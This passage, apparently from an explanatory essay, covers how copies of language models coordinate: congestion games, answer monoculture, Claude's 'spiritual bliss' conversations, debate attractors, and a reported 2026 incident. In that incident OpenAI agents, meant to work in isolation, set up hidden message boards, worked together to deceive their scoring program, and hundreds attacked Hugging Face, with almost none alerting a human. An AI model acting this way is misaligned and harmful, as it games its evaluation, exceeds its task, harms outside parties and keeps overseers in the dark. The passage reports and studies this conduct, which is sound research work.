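The agents' staggered movements probably prevented a cycle. They started at different distances from the bar and moved at most one square per step, so they could not all arrive or leave at once. They also reacted only partly to crowding. The share of agents inside that chose to stay where they were fell from 77% to 42% when the bar became crowded. In one run, an agent repeatedly left to make room for others, although nobody had assigned it that role.

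*LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) simulated 40 commuters with language models, and their route choices also settled. On the first day, all 40 chose the route that was faster when empty. Some then switched, and within 20 days the travel times on the two routes were equal. As with the coin-tossing cars, only some of the agents reacted to the congestion.

Identical agents can also crowd together without alternating. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) used two identical roads, where a trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters on that road. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. If all the agents avoided the road that was emptier in the last round, they would all stay on the other one, and every trip would take 100 minutes. If they all chose the emptier road, they would switch roads together each round, and every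 trip would still take 100 minutes.

### Why copies find it hard to differ

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured how well copies of the same model avoid giving the same answer in a single choice. Two players answered an open question, such as naming a letter or a city, without communicating. When the game rewarded matching answers, copies matched 72% of the time and pairs of people 31%. When it rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 3.5%. Two players picking from the 26 letters at random would match about 4% of the time.

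The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure. But copies that reason alike may well choose the same obscure answer, and telling them that they faced an identical copy made little difference on average. They chose different answers more often when the researchers told them to list many answers and pick one at random, raised the temperature or paired different models. Higher temperatures and mixed pairs also made it harder for the models to match in games that rewarded matching, so how similar the agents should be depends on the task.

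Repeated play also allows a solution in which some agents stop reacting. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studied a game in which the players' numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The players shared a goal instead of competing for places, but they too had to avoid all reacting at once. After learning that their total was 100 too high, human groups lowered it by about 77 on average, while language-model groups lowered it by about 139 and overshot.

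In the larger human groups, 19% of players kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer people adjusting. No language-model agent did this under any condition tested, and mixing different models did not reduce their constant switching. Training one model with rewards for staying put made it switch less.

Such habits would prevent the cycle at the charging stations even without coin tosses. If 40 cars always used the first station and 40 always used the second, the other 20 could switch stations together every evening without overloading either.

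## Copies of one model communicating freely

The language-model groups described so far had a word to choose, a question to answer or a resource to share. Copies of a model can also exchange messages with no set task. These conversations have no fixed list of options, so researchers judge what a pair has settled into by its topics and writing style.

### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on tests of the model, describes 200 conversations in which two copies talked freely for 30 turns. The copies often began with greetings, moved on to questions about their own consciousness, and ended with mutual thanks and spiritual poetry. Some late messages contained little more than emojis or a description of silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

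Estimates of how common the state was depend on what is counted. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 conversations, an average of 96 times in each. A folded-hands emoji appeared in 42.5% of them and a spiral emoji in 16.5%, but one conversation contained 2,725 spirals, about 90% of the total. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on tests with the same design, lists consciousness as the main topic in only about 35% of Opus 4's conversations, compared with about 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 most often talked about the conversation itself.

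*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) mentions the writer Scott Alexander's explanation that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth. If every reply were 10% warmer than the last, warmth would double in about 7 turns and grow 17-fold in 30. When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about 7 turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically had not reached the spiritual stage. That stage may therefore appear only when a program makes both copies keep replying after a natural goodbye.

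Some conversations reached the same state after starting very differently. In automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. This lower rate fits *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), which studied texts passed repeatedly between models and found stronger attractors in less constrained tasks. Further training (fine-tuning) could also move these attractors or change their strength.

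A state is an attractor only if the pair would return to it after a disturbance, which these frequencies do not measure. One test would be to insert a message about cooking late in a conversation and see whether the copies return to spiritual themes.

Users have run similar informal tests on other models. Copies of GPT-5.2 drifted towards engineering, and some smaller models repeated the same text word for word. Two ordinary copies of GPT-4o kept planning how to consult people about AI projects, in one sector after another. But a copy of GPT-4o whose partner had a mystical persona also wrote in a mystical style, so the partner can determine which state a model enters.

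Such examples come from few runs and are easy to misread. In one, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to be the human who had set up the conversation. This looked like a new attractor, but the experimenter had seen it happen only once. The message also began with a label that apparently marks a human's turn in the model's training format, so the model may have mistaken the conversation for a finished transcript.

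### Where debates between models end up

Ko and Geiping made a more systematic comparison, in which eight models debated copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty. In each debate, one agent supported a proposal and the other opposed it. Debates lasted 20 turns, except those between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which lasted 10. A separate program turned each reply into 384 numbers, giving similar numbers to replies with similar meanings. The researchers subtracted the average for each topic, leaving mainly differences in how the models argued, and compared the final replies.

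The conversations started close together and then moved apart, with each model's conversations moving towards their own region. Selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated them with three random seeds. Different models' conversations also ended in separate regions when neither copy had to take a side.

The paper's main measure of separation is less informative. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own final replies. Scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, and Ko and Geiping treat a score above 1 as evidence of a separate region. But practically any two models would score above 1, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two models whose replies followed exactly the same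 distribution would score about 2.

If a model's conversations on different topics converge on one state, their spread should shrink. From the first turn to the last, the spread fell by almost 40% for Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini and by 13% for Qwen 3.5, but it grew for the other five models. Those five seem to have a recognisable way of arguing, without converging on a common state in the time available.

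Copies of one model could argue alike without influencing each other, so debates between different models are better evidence of influence. In 17 pairings of different models, the two models' final replies were on average 24% closer to each other than when each model debated itself. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly farther apart.

Some of this convergence is probably trivial, because two speakers in one debate discuss the same points, whereas speakers in separate debates may not. The models' habits provide better evidence of influence. Another language model scored every reply for traits such as flattery and commenting on the conversation itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation far more than the other models did, and its partners did so more with it than with copies of themselves.

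GPT-4.1 nano moved further toward its partner's usual region than Claude Haiku did, averaging 0.67 compared with 0.27 on a scale where 0 means that a model ended where it would have with its own copy and 1 means that it moved all the way. The models also moved sideways by about 0.8 on this scale, so a mixed pair often ended up in neither model's usual region. An unknown part of both movements comes from the slight variation between repeats of the same debate.

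Agreement in style did not always mean agreement in opinion. Grok's replies became similar in style to its opponent's while their positions stayed far apart. An experimenter would have to track both to see this, since style alone would suggest that the pair had agreed.

Comparing final replies cannot show whether a pair would have left its state in a longer conversation. Ko and Geiping cite a simpler case, in which a model that kept paraphrasing its own output alternated between two versions of a text. The model repeatedly left each version, but this is cycling, so the attractor is the pair of versions.

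### The transcript as a growing memory

An agent in the naming game that remembers five matches has the same memory whether the group agreed ten rounds ago or a thousand. In a conversation between two copies, each usually reads everything both have written, so its input grows with every turn. That text can still keep the conversation on the same topic for a long time.

This growth can slowly move a conversation away from its starting point. Suppose the opening instruction and every reply are equally long. The instruction then makes up half of what the model reads before the second reply, but only a thirtieth of what it reads before the thirtieth. The rest is the models' own replies, which reflect their habits. A late change of topic may therefore be drift, like the collapse of cooperation between the two Q-learners, even if nothing unusual happened just before it.

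A long transcript can also keep a conversation on the same theme. If each reply takes up the theme of a randomly chosen earlier message, a single off-topic message has a 1-in-10 chance of shaping the next reply in a transcript of 10 messages, and a 1-in-100 chance in a transcript of 100. The pair therefore becomes harder to divert the longer it talks. If the copies respond mainly to the last few messages, one odd reply can redirect them at any time. It acts as shared noise because both copies read it.

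A conversation's chance of changing topic at each turn may rise or fall as it gets longer, whereas a metastable state has a constant chance of ending. To find out which applies, researchers could save one transcript at turn 20, continue it several hundred times and record when each continuation changes topic. They could also keep the last few messages and replace everything before them. If the topic persists, the recent messages are enough to sustain it.

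The program that runs the conversation can also cause changes. A model can read only a limited amount of text, so in a very long conversation the program has to drop or summarise the oldest messages. If that changes the topic, the change should happen when the conversation reaches about the same length in every run.

### A message board among similar agents

Many agents can share a written record in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but some found a place to leave messages for one another. Hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

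METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack. About 95% of the participants were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators used AI agents for most of the analysis and describe them as often unreliable, so the finer details are less certain than these totals.

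Three hours after the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they used the board to look for a way to deceive the program that would score them.

Messages helped agents in ways that their own memories could not. One agent near the end of its run passed its notes to another agent with the same task, and that second agent then assigned work to others. Some agents ran experiments that might ruin their own chances and posted the results for the rest. Technical faults sometimes reset an agent to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board, and one agent found messages it didn't remember writing.

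The agents probably communicated more easily because they were copies of one model. They often seemed to understand messages that looked too short to make sense on their own, and METR suggests this may be because they already shared so much context.

Conventions also formed on the board, and METR could partly trace whether agents copied them or invented them separately. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one to avoid the crowded main list, apparently without knowing of the first. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a third mailbox and created its own, seven minutes after the third had appeared. By 13 July, agents had sent 19,504 messages using mailboxes.

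The first two mailboxes suggest that similar agents with the same problem find the same solution independently. The later copying shows that some agents also influenced others. A final count of mailboxes could not distinguish independent solutions from copied ones.

### Who joined the attack

On 11 July, one agent posted a discovery about Hugging Face, and another repeated it and posted a version that others could use. Participation among agents on the board rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%. METR got the 90% figure by following 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack.

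METR also had an AI analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The categories overlap:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Most of the agents therefore seem to have joined because the same discovery looked useful for the same purpose, not because others had joined. Other agents' behaviour still mattered in some cases. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because its peers were taking part.

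About 500 agents on the board never joined the attack. Fewer than 54 of them could have been among the 533 agents METR followed, so roughly nine-tenths of the non-participants were outside that group. Many had probably finished before the attack or used the board only at other times. Refusal seems to have been rare. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out entirely, and another that took part but avoided actions it considered too harmful.

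Agents could also restrain one another through the board. One agent asked whether it should email a stranger to request access to some data, another objected on ethical grounds, and the first dropped the idea. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human to what was happening, and only three to six that considered it.

### Whether this was a switch

The attack does not fit the definition of a spontaneous switch, because the agents on the board had hardly settled into a shared behaviour. Within three days, their main activity changed from solving tasks together to deceiving the scoring program and then to attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI also changed the group's membership by starting more agents on 10 and 11 July.

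The agents also changed their own environment. Each discovery gave them new options, and every agent on the board could read about it. A change the group causes can still be internal, but the agents were no longer choosing among the same behaviours. The spread of the attack looks more like drift driven by a growing shared memory than a chance move between two attractors.

The attack declined at least partly because of outside causes. Early on 12 July, many runs stopped at once, including those of all eleven agents that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects an external process. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

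Without a control group, we also cannot tell how many agents would have attacked on their own. The thousands that never used the board are a poor comparison, because the agents that found it had usually received impossible tasks. A controlled experiment could copy the board as it stood on 10 July into several sealed simulations, each with the same agents. Some groups would see every message, and others would see the discoveries but not who had joined. Comparing them would show how much of the spread came from information and how much from following others.

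Andrea Baronchelli, who worked on the first naming-game experiments with language models, interprets the incident as a form of collective cognition. In *AI: the swarm is here*, Baronchelli (2026) argues that the agents' abilities lay partly in their shared memory and division of labour, and that this required neither consciousness nor a central mind. METR's findings, published later, support much of this view. METR judges that the group reached some results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

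Baronchelli also expects that groups of agents may gain new abilities when they reach certain sizes, and that agents that are alike may amplify an error they share. The incident does not show whether the first idea is right, because nobody ran smaller groups under the same conditions.

The July agents seem to have invented the message board again instead of restoring the one OpenAI removed, which qualifies his claim that they rebuilt their channel. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, and the new board came from runs that started the following day or later. The agent that founded it did not know about another board that had appeared five hours before its own. The agents may have learned the habit in training, where agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. If so, erasing the messages removed the group's written memory but left the tendency to create a new board in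 the model's weights.
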